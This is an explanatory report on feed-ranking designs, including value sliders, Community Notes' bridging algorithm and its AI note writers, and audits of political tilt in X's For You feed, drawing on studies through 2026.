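Smaller decisions also shape a list. When two entries overlapped, the software kept whichever came first, so the order of the source lists helped determine which wording users saw. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues add that popular language models tend to reflect Western values, and that this could affect the labels. Such a bias would be hard to detect because there are no objectively correct labels to compare against. All the study's participants lived in the United States.

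Kolluri and colleagues would let users and communities propose their own values for others to adopt. This raises the question of who would run the collection of proposed values. They describe two options, a committee that reviews each proposal or a rule that admits anything not expressly forbidden, but don't choose between them.

### A feed that echoes its user

Values are correlated with politics, so a person who gives tradition or equality more weight in their feed may unintentionally filter out posts from the other political side. Kolluri and colleagues call this a "values-based filter bubble". Ziv Epstein told Stanford HAI that re-ranking by values is not a cure-all and could do little more than echo personal tastes. The closest evidence comes from Milli's stated-preference feed, where tweets from the other side became rarer.

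Defenders of ranking by values can answer that engagement ranking already creates bubbles and gives people no controls for leaving them. One participant in the think-aloud study hoped to use values to find opponents worth reading, because the existing feed showed "the worst of it". It is not known whether many people would use the sliders this way.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far anyone can move a value from its usual level, so that nobody could mute a competing value completely. Another option is to mix in posts that appeal across divides. Michael Bernstein, senior author on the X study, wants feeds to balance confrontation and flattery. These proposals are sensible, but they give up part of the original idea, because someone other than the user has to decide where the limits lie and how much to mix in.

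### When the platform sets the weights

The formula works just as well if a company sets the weights for everybody. The company could increase the weight on lawfulness during a protest, or reduce the weight on equality, by changing one number. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues warn of this danger from governments as well as platforms. They reply that people could re-rank their feeds privately on their own devices, and that outsiders could use the same value labels to audit what a platform promotes.

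Both defences are useful but limited. These extensions can only reorder the posts that the platform sends, and they generally don't work in phone apps. The study of 715 users shows that audits are possible, but they are slow. The researchers collected those feeds in autumn 2024 and published in August 2026, by which time X had replaced its ranker.

A platform that offered sliders would keep a good deal of influence too, because it would choose the list of values, the starting positions and the model that labels the posts. *Alexandria* first showed people five values, and its designers warn that this choice may have affected which others people explored.

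Users would probably not notice a change in the weights. Even people who had just set several sliders themselves and were shown two feeds side by side picked the wrong one in nearly four trials out of ten.

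## Community Notes and ranking by agreement across divides

Sliders for values let people build a feed that favors their own side. Bridging-based ranking places items higher when people who usually disagree approve of them. Its largest deployment is Community Notes, in which volunteers on X write short corrections to misleading posts and rate one another's notes. The ratings determine which notes everyone sees under a post. Community Notes doesn't order the For You feed, but it has used bridging since 2022 and provides far more evidence about bridging than any feed does.

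Twitter launched the system in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch. At first it displayed a note if at least 84% of raters found it helpful, so a large group of like-minded raters could push through a note that their opponents thought unfair. Twitter switched to bridging on 28 February 2022.

### How the scoring works

A rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe a model that predicts every rating as a sum:

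predicted rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

The overall mean reflects how readily people rate notes helpful in general, and the rater intercept reflects how generous one person is. The two factors are the rater's and the note's positions on a line. The model estimates these positions from past ratings, without data on anyone's politics, and places people who like the same notes close together. In practice, the line runs roughly from the political left to the right. If a rater and a note are on the same side, the product of their factors is positive, which raises the predicted rating. The note intercept is the helpfulness that remains after the model accounts for generosity and viewpoint.

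The technique, called matrix factorization, comes from programs that predict how each user will rate a film. X shows a note to everyone if the note's intercept is high enough, instead of personalizing the result for each user. The threshold was 0.40 in 2022, and *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) gives the same figure as typical today. In the 2022 version, a note at −0.08 or below counted as "not helpful", and anything in between stayed at "needs more ratings".

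In a simplified example, the overall mean and rater intercepts are zero, and every rater stands at either +1 or −1.

| | Raters at +1 | Raters at −1 | Simple average | Note factor | Note intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note R | 16 of 16 say helpful | 0 of 4 say helpful | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Note S | 7 of 10 say helpful | 7 of 10 say helpful | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |

For Note R, the model predicts 0.5 + (1 × 0.5) = 1 on one side and 0.5 + (−1 × 0.5) = 0 on the other, which matches the ratings exactly. For Note S it predicts 0.7 on both sides. A simple average prefers Note R, and bridging prefers Note S. The intercept here is the midpoint between the two sides' averages, so the four raters at −1 count for as much as the sixteen at +1. (The 0.40 threshold doesn't apply to these figures, because real intercepts come on top of a mean that isn't zero.)

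### Why one-sided support counts for little

The example leaves out regularization, a penalty on large numbers that the model has to balance against accurate predictions. Wojcik and colleagues set the penalty at 0.15 times the square of each intercept but only 0.03 times the square of each factor, so an intercept is penalized five times as heavily as a factor of the same size.

Suppose ten raters, all at +1, find a note helpful and nobody on the other side has rated it. An intercept of 1 and a factor of 0 would predict these ratings perfectly, as would an intercept of 0 and a factor of 1, or any other pair that adds up to 1. The penalty determines which pair the model uses. It is 0.15 for the first pair and 0.03 for the second, and it is lowest, at 0.025, with an intercept of about 0.17 and a factor of about 0.83. The model therefore attributes most of the support to a shared viewpoint, and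 the note's intercept stays well below 0.40. If ten raters at −1 also found the note helpful, a large factor would predict the wrong ratings for them, so the intercept would have to rise.

Twitter chose this design because it would rather miss a good note than display a bad one. The penalty also holds back notes with few ratings, since these provide too little evidence to outweigh it.

### Whether bridging chose better notes

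Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, tested the method in surveys of Twitter users outside the pilot. Some saw a misleading tweet alone and others saw it with a note. In a December 2021 survey of 7,387 people, notes chosen by the 84% rule made readers 22% less likely to agree with the tweet's claim, and those chosen by bridging made them 41% less likely. The bridging notes also scored higher for helpfulness than notes chosen by the baseline methods, by about three percentage points among Democrats and about ten among Republicans.

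Twitter used that survey to choose its algorithm from several candidates, which tends to exaggerate the winner's performance. A new survey of 15,935 people in April 2022 found a 26% reduction, with no significant difference between the parties. The later figure is safer to rely on and is still a sizeable effect for a sentence or two of text, though the new survey didn't retest the 84% rule.

The switch may also have changed how volunteers responded to one another's notes. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, compared 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors from the months before and after it. Contributors rejected one another's notes more often after the switch, raising the share of negative interactions from 0.32 to 0.39. But the rejections followed party lines less predictably, and a score for how cleanly contributors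 split into two camps fell from 0.740 to 0.649.

Ten independent evaluators also judged 160 of the notes and gave higher scores to those from after the switch (28.8 on average, against 15.5), but that difference could easily be due to chance. The system was growing quickly at the time, so the change in behaviour may have other causes, although it also appeared among contributors who were active in both periods.

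### Effects on sharing

The clearest evidence on how notes affect sharing comes from an experiment in which Twitter randomly showed notes to some users and hid them from others. People who saw a note were 25 to 34% less likely to like or retweet the post.

Later studies had to work without random assignment. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) used other posts to estimate what would have happened to each post without a note. Notes reduced views, likes, replies and reposts, with the largest effects on posts that were already drawing a lot of engagement or that got their note early. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a 46% drop in reposts after a note appears. It also cites a separate study in which notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62%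 on average and roughly doubled the odds that the author would delete the post.

Notes seem to do less to change the behavior of the people they correct (*Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, 2026). A correction limits the damage from one post, but there is no good evidence that it stops the user from posting misleading content again.

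### Notes that arrive late or never appear

Most notes never reach the public. Of the 1.85 million written by January 2025, only 7.9% had "helpful" status, according to Selvam and colleagues. Another 4.0% were "not helpful", and 88.1% still needed more ratings. The share is slightly higher when counted by post, since several people may write notes on the same one. About 13% of posts with notes written for them display one, according to Bertani and colleagues.

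Some of those notes deserved to fail, and some were attached to posts that needed no correction. Notes can also stall because too few people rate them, even without disagreement. Miller and colleagues report that a note effectively needs ten ratings before it can appear, and that 54% of undecided notes have fewer than that.

A note can also disappear after X has displayed it. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that this happened to 30.2% of the displayed notes it studied, and more often to notes about politics or health.

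Delay is just as serious. In *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025), the median time to a post's first helpful note was 15.3 hours, and a minority of very slow cases pulled the average up to 65.7 hours. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of four years of research, estimates that a post has typically reached 80% of its audience by the time its note appears, after about 15 hours. If reposts follow the same pattern, a note that cuts later reposts by 46% prevents only about 9% of all reposts. This is a rough calculation, and a note that appears in the first hour could prevent many more.

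*Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found that the median time before anyone wrote a note on a health post was 10.4 hours, and that voting took another 7.2 hours. Writing was the slower stage, which is one reason to involve language models.

### Coordinated rating and what outsiders can check

Because a note needs support from both sides, blocking one is easier than getting one approved. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that refuted a false story about Jacqueline Kennedy and earned "helpful" status in about three hours. The post's author then asked the more than 160,000 subscribers of a Telegram channel to rate the note unhelpful, and after about a day it lost its status. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism found at least twenty other such appeals from that channel and one other. They couldn't know how many subscribers complied, or whether the note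 would have lost its status anyway.

Faking agreement across divides takes more effort, but Selvam and colleagues showed on past data that a coordinated group could sometimes do it. X has since added defences.

That research was possible because X publishes the scoring code and the ratings, with a delay of 48 hours. This openness helps honest critics as well as manipulators. *Request a Note* (2025) ran the published method independently and got the same status as X for 99.7% of notes. Outsiders can therefore confirm that the published rule decides which notes appear, which they cannot do for the For You feed.

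### Meta's adoption

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its US fact-checking programme, in which outside organizations reviewed posts. It replaced the programme with notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta's *Community Notes*, updated in September 2026, says the company doesn't want to be "the arbiters of truth" and that it leaves writing and rating the notes to the community. TikTok and YouTube have introduced similar features.

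Meta uses the same kind of scoring as X, and says it judges whether contributors hold different views partly by how they have rated things before. But the evidence from X may not apply to Meta, because someone who reads family news on Facebook may have little in common with a volunteer who rates political posts on X, and a new system has fewer past ratings from which to estimate its raters' views.

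Dropping professional fact-checkers may also weaken Community Notes. Miller and colleagues cite research in which notes on previously documented misinformation were twice as likely to cite fact-checking sources as other sources. If fact-checking organizations lose income and publish less, volunteers will have fewer fact-checks to cite.

### Notes written by language models

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed that both people and language models write notes, but that only people rate them. X adopted this arrangement in September 2025, when it let outside developers connect AI writers to the system. These AI writers choose from posts for which users have requested a note or asked Grok whether the post is true.

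To qualify, an AI writer has to submit 50 trial notes, which software checks for working links, abuse and opinionated wording. After that, its daily allowance depends on how humans rate its notes. X subtracts the "not helpful" notes from the "helpful" ones and divides by the total. A writer that scores 10% may publish 50 notes a day, and one that scores 20% may publish 500. By mid-2026, 65 accounts had started the process and 19 were active.

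X runs the largest AI writer, called the Community Writer. In June 2026 it produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that reached "helpful" status, while using only 22% of the ratings. The number of notes X displays each day rose by 86% in the year after AI writers arrived.

X's team calls the AI notes additive because 42% of posts with a helpful note had no human proposal. They take this as a sign that people were satisfied with the AI note. It could also mean that people stopped proposing notes because the AI proposed them first, since the Community Writer published the earliest surviving note on 60% of the posts it shared with another writer. Even so, human writers still cover subjects that the models miss, as 30% of posts with a helpful note had no AI proposal.

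Models now determine much of what human raters see, although the raters decide which notes become public. For each post, two versions of Grok search for evidence and draft notes, and other models predict whether raters would approve them. In the largest pool of flagged posts, the Community Writer drafted notes for 76,787 posts but submitted notes for only 8,981. Another model monitors incoming ratings and may delete a note after as few as three. These filters save volunteers' time, but they may also remove a note that would have changed people's minds after a poor start.

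In February 2026 X went further with Collaborative Notes, in which Grok drafts a note and contributors rate it and suggest changes. *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (Engadget) reports that the system then assesses whether a new version is a "meaningful improvement". This shifts some editorial judgment from people to software, although people still rate the result.

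### How AI and human notes compare

For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. It published 1,614 notes, and they used 108,169 ratings to compare these with 1,332 human notes on the same posts.

| Measure | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of ratings | 22 | 51 |
| Reached "helpful" status | 13.07% | 18.02% |
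| Reached "not helpful" status | 1.12% | 4.13% |
| Average helpfulness score, using only people who rated every note on the post | 0.21 | 0.18 |

The human notes appeared more often, but they had an unfair advantage. X released posts to AI writers only after enough users had flagged them, so when a post had both kinds of note, the human one came first 66% of the time and collected more ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher.

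Individual ratings also favoured the AI, and raters more often described its notes as neutral and well sourced. On a scale from 0 to 1, AI notes scored about 0.10 higher among raters near the political centre, nearly as much higher among left-leaning raters, and only about 0.01 higher among right-leaning raters. "Better across the spectrum" therefore somewhat overstates the result, but right-leaning raters didn't mark the AI notes down, even though X labels them as AI-written. The AI did best on health and conspiracy theories, where authoritative sources are easy to find, and had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content.

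The Columbia Journalism Review found some AI notes with basic factual errors, including one that called Donald Trump a "private citizen", but human raters kept each one from appearing. One bot later corrected its own wrong note about a video of the "No Kings" protests and attached a screenshot of it.

### Can bridging order a whole feed?

A Community Note is meant only to add context to a post, and raters say directly whether it is helpful. Posts in a feed may inform, amuse or console, and a like can mean any of these. A new post also has no reactions yet, so to rank it by agreement from the start, a platform would have to predict how different groups will respond. A language model can attempt this from the text alone.

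One of the five rankers in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the six-month experiment on Facebook, Reddit and X, favored posts that both Democrats and Republicans were likely to value. Stray and colleagues call it Diverse Approval and assigned it to 1,433 people. GPT-4o-mini scored political and social posts from 1 to 5 on how "valuable, interesting, and engaging" an average Democrat and an average Republican would find them. A post needed at least 3 from both to pass, and its overall score was the lower of the two. A post with scores of 3 and 4 therefore passed with a 3, while one with 5 and 2 failed. The ranker then replaced the political posts in people's feeds with passing posts from relatively neutral news outlets, civic groups and elected officials.

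Polarization fell slightly in this group, but the change wasn't statistically significant on its own. People in the group also spent less time on X, whereas the other four rankers appeared to increase time spent there. The ranker that added credible news produced a statistically significant reduction in polarization of 0.044 standard deviations, and it didn't select the news based on whether both parties would like it.

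This is weak evidence against bridging because the experiment tested the model's guesses about approval, which the team did not systematically check against the opinions of actual Democrats and Republicans. If GPT-4o-mini's guesses reflected caricatures of both parties, or other errors that language models make as judges, the feed may have contained little that both sides valued. The ranker also changed where posts came from, so its effects can't be attributed to the scoring alone. A better test would use real approval from both sides, as Community Notes does. Meta once ranked comments partly by approval from diverse groups.

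Across all five rankers, people's general trust in others rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. Empathy for the other party and support for political violence didn't change detectably.

### Simulated feeds

Törnberg, Valeeva and colleagues also tested bridging on simulated users in *Simulating Social Media Using Large Language Models to Evaluate Alternative News Feed Algorithms* (2023). They gave language models the profiles of respondents to a large American election survey. The simulated users read and shared news, and liked or commented on one another's messages, under three different feeds. The first showed popular posts from accounts the user followed, the second showed popular posts from everybody, and the third favoured posts that people with opposing politics had liked. The third feed, which used bridging, produced the most constructive conversation across party lines and less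 toxicity.

A simulation like this costs little to run, harms nobody, and can expose a design that fails even under favorable assumptions. It can't show that real people would behave the same way. Developers train chatbots to be polite, so simulated partisans may calm down more easily than human ones. They also don't close the app out of boredom, have no careers to advance by learning what the new ranker promotes, and have no feelings about the other party that could improve or worsen.

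### Objections and replies

Critics worry that bridging rewards whatever the comfortable majority already accepts. The example partly answers this worry, since four raters on one side counted for as much as sixteen on the other. But bridging also gives each side something close to a veto. A correct note about a claim that most of one party believes needs approval from people who believe the claim. Polarizing posts may be the ones where a correction matters most, but Bertani and colleagues point to evidence that such posts are less likely to get a note that passes.

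Aviv Ovadya and Luke Thorburn, two of the main proponents of bridging, describe its aim as trust and understanding across divides, which leaves room for productive conflict. Thorburn is also on the team behind the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, whose paper describes the goal as making conflict constructive, without trying to "eliminate conflict or enforce consensus." Community Notes gives some support to the claim that bridging leaves room for conflict, since its contributors argued more after the switch to bridging, though less along party lines.

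Minorities have a stronger complaint, because a group too small to define one end of the scale has no veto, and the model treats its objections like ordinary bad ratings. In the 2022 version, Twitter also discarded people's ratings if fewer than 66% of those it checked matched the system's provisional verdicts. That rule removed careless raters, but it may also have removed people who were often right when most others were wrong. Reformers have often begun with claims that both major parties rejected, and a feed that ranked only by cross-party approval would have ranked those claims low.

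Defenders of bridging can reply that ranking by engagement doesn't protect minorities either, and that bridging can be one signal among several. They can also point out that a post stays up when the note meant to correct it fails. Their reply is stronger for notes than for feeds, where a low rank can make a post practically invisible.

X's model also represents disagreement along a single axis, from left to right. If religious people in both parties disliked a note and secular people in both parties liked it, the note would appear to have mixed ratings and no partisan slant. Wojcik and colleagues found that adding a second axis reduced prediction error only slightly, from 0.076 to 0.073, but their data came from a small American pilot, and they expected to add more axes as the system grew. Selvam and colleagues report that X still uses one axis, for practical reasons. Outsiders can test alternatives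 because the data are public, and *Two Fault Lines* (2026) fits a version with two axes. A related weakness is that regularization places people with few ratings near the middle, where they resemble fair-minded neutrals. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) argues that these apparent neutrals affect a note's score most.

Finally, bridging filters out notes that please only one side, but it can't filter out false notes that both sides approve of. Displayed notes have been largely accurate where researchers have checked them. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found 97% of the notes it examined about COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate, but that study came before AI writers. X has since trained a version of Grok on what raters found helpful, and it filters Grok's drafts by predicted approval, so the notes should become better at winning approval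 whether or not they become more accurate. Miller and colleagues measure the quality of those notes by how raters judged them and don't separately check whether they were true.

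## Audits of X's feed for political tilt

Outsiders can rerun the scoring for Community Notes but not the For You ranker. To check the feed for political tilt, researchers therefore have to audit it by testing from outside what it shows, favours or suppresses. Most audits have found a tilt to the right, though they differ on its size, and the best audits measured rankers that X has since replaced.

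### Audits since January 2026

By early December 2026, nobody appeared to have published an audit of party tilt in the ranker whose code X released that January. The nearest thing to one is a count of antisemitic posts. According to a post shared by Szántó (2026), the Combat Antisemitism Movement, a campaign group, captured the feed of one of its leaders six times over two days in November. The group checked 2,810 posts, excluding adverts, and judged 36% of those from accounts he didn't follow to be antisemitic, compared with 2.8% of those from accounts he did.

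Those figures are alarming for that user, but they come from one feed, and he began counting because the feed had already changed. Someone who campaigns against antisemitism may also stop to read such posts or argue with them, and X's formula gives points for both. His count doesn't measure how often other people see this material.

Several audits published in 2026 used older data. *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (Gault, 2026) used the present tense to describe the study of values in 715 users' feeds, but Epstein and colleagues collected those feeds in autumn 2024. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) examined code from September 2025 and left out the January rewrite.

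In March 2026 the Finnish think tank Sitra published *Algorithms and democracy*, an audit of the feeds of 18- to 24-year-olds in France, Romania and Finland. Politis' *Study Finds TikTok, Instagram And X Push More Right-Wing Content* reports that right-leaning posts appeared 58% more often than left-leaning ones. That average pools X with TikTok and Instagram, so it is a poor guide to X alone. A report published in March could also have covered at most the new ranker's first weeks.

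### Three ways to test a feed

Researchers can randomly assign real users to different feeds and compare the users afterwards. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so any later difference between them comes from the feed or from chance. This is the best way to learn what a feed does to people's opinions, but it is expensive, and it usually compares two whole feeds, so it can't show which part of the system caused the difference. A platform can run such experiments far more easily than outsiders can, but then the platform decides whether they happen.

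A cheaper method uses test accounts, often called sock puppets, which researchers create and control. They can give two accounts the same habits and change one detail, such as the politicians each follows. This shows what the system serves to such accounts, but not how the posts affect people. A new account with scripted habits also may not get the same feed as a person with a ten-year history.

The last method compares views, likes or other engagement data before and after some date. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) does this for Facebook's ranking changes in 2016, 2018 and 2021. A statistical model fitted to data from before each change forecasts what would have happened without it, and the researchers treat the gap between the forecast and the real figures as the effect of the change. Researchers can use this method on past events that nobody planned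 to study, but they can't easily separate a change in ranking from a change in what people post or want to read. After one of the Facebook changes, for example, the volume of political posts rose by 4.2% within a year, apparently because people were publishing more of them.

### The experiment in Nature

The best evidence on whether X's feed changes political opinions comes from a 2023 experiment. Germain Gauthier, Roland Hodler, Philine Widmer and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya published it in *Nature* in February 2026 as *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. They recruited nearly 5,000 active users in the United States and randomly assigned each to the For You feed or the chronological Following feed for seven weeks. Costa's *Does X's Algorithm Push Politics to the Right?* reports that the team worked without X's help and paid participants to stay on their assigned feed. The researchers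 surveyed participants before and after the experiment and collected more than 260,000 posts from the two feeds.

Among participants who were using the chronological feed when the experiment began, those who switched to For You ended up with more conservative views than those who stayed on it. They were more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans emphasize, such as inflation, immigration and crime. They were also more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and to hold pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine.

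These shifts were about 0.1 standard deviations on several measures. If opinions follow a bell curve, a shift of that size moves someone from the middle to about the 54th percentile. That is small for one person, but seven weeks is a short time and X has many users. The feed had no detectable effect on which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other side. Hodler's university suggests that opinions on current issues may change faster than party loyalties (University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026)).

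Other participants, who started on For You and moved to the chronological feed, did not shift back to the left. The researchers attribute this asymmetry to the accounts people follow. For You promoted posts by conservative activists and demoted those by traditional news outlets, and people new to it began following some of those activists. Long-time For You users probably follow such accounts already, so they still see those posts in the chronological feed. Nature Asia reports that switching to the chronological feed had little effect on whom people followed.

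This explanation fits the data well, but the experiment randomized which feed people saw, not which accounts they followed, so two other explanations remain possible. People may keep an opinion after the posts that prompted it have gone. People who had chosen the chronological feed may also have been more open to persuasion by For You than its regular users, who had seen it for years. A follow-up could settle this by asking a random half of For You users to unfollow the activists before switching to the chronological feed.

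Only For You includes posts from strangers, so the experiment measured the combined effect of different posts and a different order. All its data predate the 2026 ranker by at least two years. The experiment shows that X's feed once moved opinions to the right, but not whether the present one does.

### Meta's feeds in the 2020 election

The two experiments that academics ran with Meta during the 2020 US election found no measurable effect on political attitudes in general, just as they found none on polarization. In one of them, Andrew Guess and colleagues switched people to a newest-first feed. A third study from the project, which measured exposure without changing it, found that audiences for political news on Facebook were divided by ideology, and unevenly so, according to the review of this research by Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*

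The results from Facebook and X conflict less than they seem to. Guess and colleagues took the algorithm away from people who already had it, and when the researchers in 2023 did the same on X, they also found no effect, as heise online's *Elon Musk's Opinion Machine* points out. Only the X experiment also gave the algorithm to people who had not been using it, and all of its political effects appeared in that group. If Facebook's ranking had influenced its users years earlier, through the pages they joined or the opinions they formed, a test that switched it off in 2020 could easily have missed that influence.

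The platforms also differ. Many people use Facebook mainly to keep up with friends and family, while X in 2023 was already highly politicized and had just changed owners. Gauthier and colleagues caution that the effects depend on the context. The timing may also matter, since many voters have made up their minds by the last months of a presidential campaign. Introducing a ranked Facebook feed to people who have never had one would separate these explanations, but nobody has run that test.

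### What test accounts saw

*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) describes the most thorough test-account audit of X, which ran from 5 to 28 November 2024, starting on the day of the US presidential election. The researchers created 1,120 accounts and had GPT-4o operate them. Each account had one of 14 personas, which combined census demographics with a Pew Research Center political type, from "Faith and Flag Conservatives" to "Progressive Left".

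The model first chose accounts to follow from X's page of suggestions. It then browsed in eight daily sessions of about ten minutes, four on each feed, and decided whether to like each post, follow its author, read the replies or move on. The accounts it ran never posted. In total, X showed them more than 200,000 posts, which a language model labelled by political leaning. The researchers checked the labelling method against 200 human-labelled posts.

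Amplification here means the share of some kind of post in For You divided by its share in Following, minus 1. Right-leaning posts made up 14.9% of the Following feed. Their share of For You was 23.3% higher, at about 18.4%, so a user would see three or four more of them in every hundred posts.

| Kind of post | Share of Following feed | Change in For You, all accounts | Left-leaning accounts | Right-leaning accounts |
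|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1%* | −1.4%* | −17.0% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0%* |
| Polarizing | 14.0% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |

*Not statistically distinguishable from no change.

For You amplified right-leaning posts by about the same amount whatever the account's politics. It did not amplify left-leaning posts for left-leaning accounts, as it would have if it only gave people more of their own side. Left-leaning accounts also got far more toxic posts, and right-leaning accounts got fewer posts from the other side.

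But the Following feed is an imperfect baseline. It already contained more than twice as many right-leaning posts as left-leaning ones, and the accounts had picked whom to follow from X's suggestions. Any tilt in those suggestions would affect both feeds, so the comparison would miss it. The timing could instead have led the audit to overstate the tilt, because it began as Republicans were winning an election, when their posts may have been drawing unusual attention from everyone. Morosini and colleagues acknowledge that the period was exceptional, that their accounts were all new, and that GPT-4o's biases in choosing what to like may have shaped what X showed the accounts next.

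They also changed the age, gender or location that some accounts displayed, without changing the persona's behaviour. On average this made little difference. But 26 of 252 comparisons were statistically significant, about twice as many as chance would produce, and the direction of the effects varied between personas. An audit that reports only averages could therefore miss unequal treatment of a particular group.

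Bekavac and Mayer cite another audit with test accounts during the 2024 campaign, which also found a right-leaning bias in the default feeds of new accounts. Smaller tests are common but harder to interpret. People vs Big Tech ran six X accounts in France for five days, three set up to show interest in left-wing politicians and three in right-wing ones. Their feeds contained 630 posts from politicians and parties. With so few accounts, one odd feed could change the result.

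Before Germany's election of February 2025, the campaign group Global Witness set up accounts that followed four parties and their leaders: the conservative CDU, the centre-left SPD, the Greens and the far-right AfD. On X, 64% of the political content shown to these accounts supported the AfD, which about 20% of voters backed (Mezha (2025)). Nieman Lab reports that most of the rightward lean across the platforms came from accounts the testers had not followed. On Instagram, 96% of the content came from the eight accounts they did follow, and the lean was smaller.

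The party's share of voters is the wrong baseline, though, because if AfD supporters wrote half of all the political posts on X, even a neutral ranker would fill far more than 20% of the political content it showed with their posts. *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025) used a better baseline, all the public posts of 436 German politicians. The default feed still showed more from the AfD than from any other party. Engagement explained part of this, and unknown factors linked to party explained another part. The feed over-represented both extremes of the party spectrum, so "right-wing tilt" only partly describes the result.

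### Musk's reach in the summer of 2024

Critics have long accused Musk of raising the visibility of his own posts and those of people who share his views. The summer of 2024, when he endorsed Trump, is an unusually bad time to test this with a before-and-after comparison. Musk made the endorsement in July, on the day a gunman tried to kill Trump, and Joe Biden left the race eight days later. Any of these events would have sent people to X to read about politics.

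Researchers usually handle such events by comparing two groups. Suppose posts by Republican accounts averaged 100,000 views before mid-July and 150,000 afterwards, while posts by Democratic accounts rose from 100,000 to 120,000. Posts by Republican accounts then gained 30,000 more views on average. To attribute that gap to the ranker, a researcher has to assume that the news raised interest in both parties equally, which is hard to believe after an assassination attempt on the Republican candidate. Musk's own account is even harder to assess this way, because no other account is a good match for it.

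Reactions per view would be a more useful clue. If the public had become more interested in Musk, likes per view should have stayed the same or risen. If X had pushed his posts on people who didn't care for them, views should have risen faster than likes. But likes per view could also fall without a change in ranking, because a post that spreads beyond its author's fans tends to reach less enthusiastic readers. A sudden jump in views is therefore a good reason to ask X for its records, though it is only weak evidence that someone changed the ranking.

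Schneider (2025) made the opposite accusation in *Can't Blame Jack Dorsey This Time*, an article on the conservative site NewsBusters, claiming that X still boosted Democratic members of Congress over Republican ones. In principle, this claim and the findings in *Nature* could both be true, since the main beneficiaries in the *Nature* findings were activists, not elected politicians.

### How a tilt can arise without intent

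A ranker trained on engagement can favour one party without containing any rule about parties, as Wiedemann argued when X published its new code. This happens when one side's posts draw more of the reactions that the formula rewards.

X's August 2026 weights were 0.5 for a like and 5 for a reply. Suppose readers have a 4% chance of liking either of two typical posts, one from each political side, but a 0.6% chance of replying to the first and a 0.9% chance of replying to the second.

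- First post: (0.5 × 0.04) + (5 × 0.006) = 0.050
- Second post: (0.5 × 0.04) + (5 × 0.009) = 0.065

Three extra replies per thousand readers give the second post a 30% higher score. If there is room for only one, the feed always shows the second, so a small difference in reactions can become a large difference in exposure. Some people who see the second post will then follow its author, which brings more reactions for the ranker to learn from.

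Twitter's own study, published before Musk bought the company, found that its algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the left in six of the seven countries studied. Twitter's managers at the time were not known for favouring conservatives. A rightward tilt on its own is therefore weak evidence of Musk's intentions, though the finding doesn't rule out deliberate bias under his ownership.

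Li and Gao show a similar effect with misinformation. They rebuilt X's 2023 ranker and simulated how it would spread tweets from the 2024 campaign. Tweets that linked to unreliable sites got a smaller share of their engagement from replies than other tweets (33.0% against 46.4%) and a larger share from likes and reposts. Because the ranker's formula adds all types of engagement together, those quick reactions made up for the missing replies, and the tweets got more exposure than they would have if replies had been essential. Changing the formula's weights barely helped and sometimes made the gap wider. Holding back any tweet predicted to draw few replies or quotes worked better.

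The simulation concerns credibility rather than party. It also treats replies as a sign of thought, which is questionable for X, where Epstein and colleagues found that people's replies had almost no relation to their values. But the simulation does show how an advantage can come from the form of the equation, where people are unlikely to look for bias.

### Telling favour from side effect

To separate favouritism from engagement, an auditor would first compare posts that draw similar reactions. If the tilt disappears, engagement explains it. If some of it remains, as in the German study, the rest could be favouritism or something the auditor failed to measure, such as the effect of paid checkmarks. The 2023 code boosted paying authors, so if activists on one side bought more subscriptions, their side would have gained reach from a rule with no political criteria. Those explicit boosts no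 longer run in the September 2025 code, according to Bekavac and Mayer, but its ranking model still receives each author's checkmark status as an input.

A more direct test is to change one input to the ranker. Bekavac and Mayer suggest scoring matched posts with the author's checkmark switched on and off. An auditor could test for political tilt the same way, by giving the ranker two authors with identical engagement records and opposite politics. Outsiders can't run either test on the live system, though EU law gives approved researchers a way to request some of the data they would need.

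Neither test would show what anyone at X intended. To learn that, an investigator would need the company's internal messages, the dates on which it changed settings, and the results of its own experiments. These records might also show that X knowingly kept a tilt it had not set out to create. For example, its engineers might have found that a high weight on replies favoured one party, and its managers might have kept that weight because it also raised engagement.

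X may have been able to measure its feed's political tilt itself. In the September 2025 code, Grok could label each post as politically left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, the label is only for metrics and doesn't affect recommendations, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that contradicts this. The code can also record how many posts of each kind it served to each user, which would show how far each user's feed leaned. That logging is off by default, and only X knows whether it ever turned it on.

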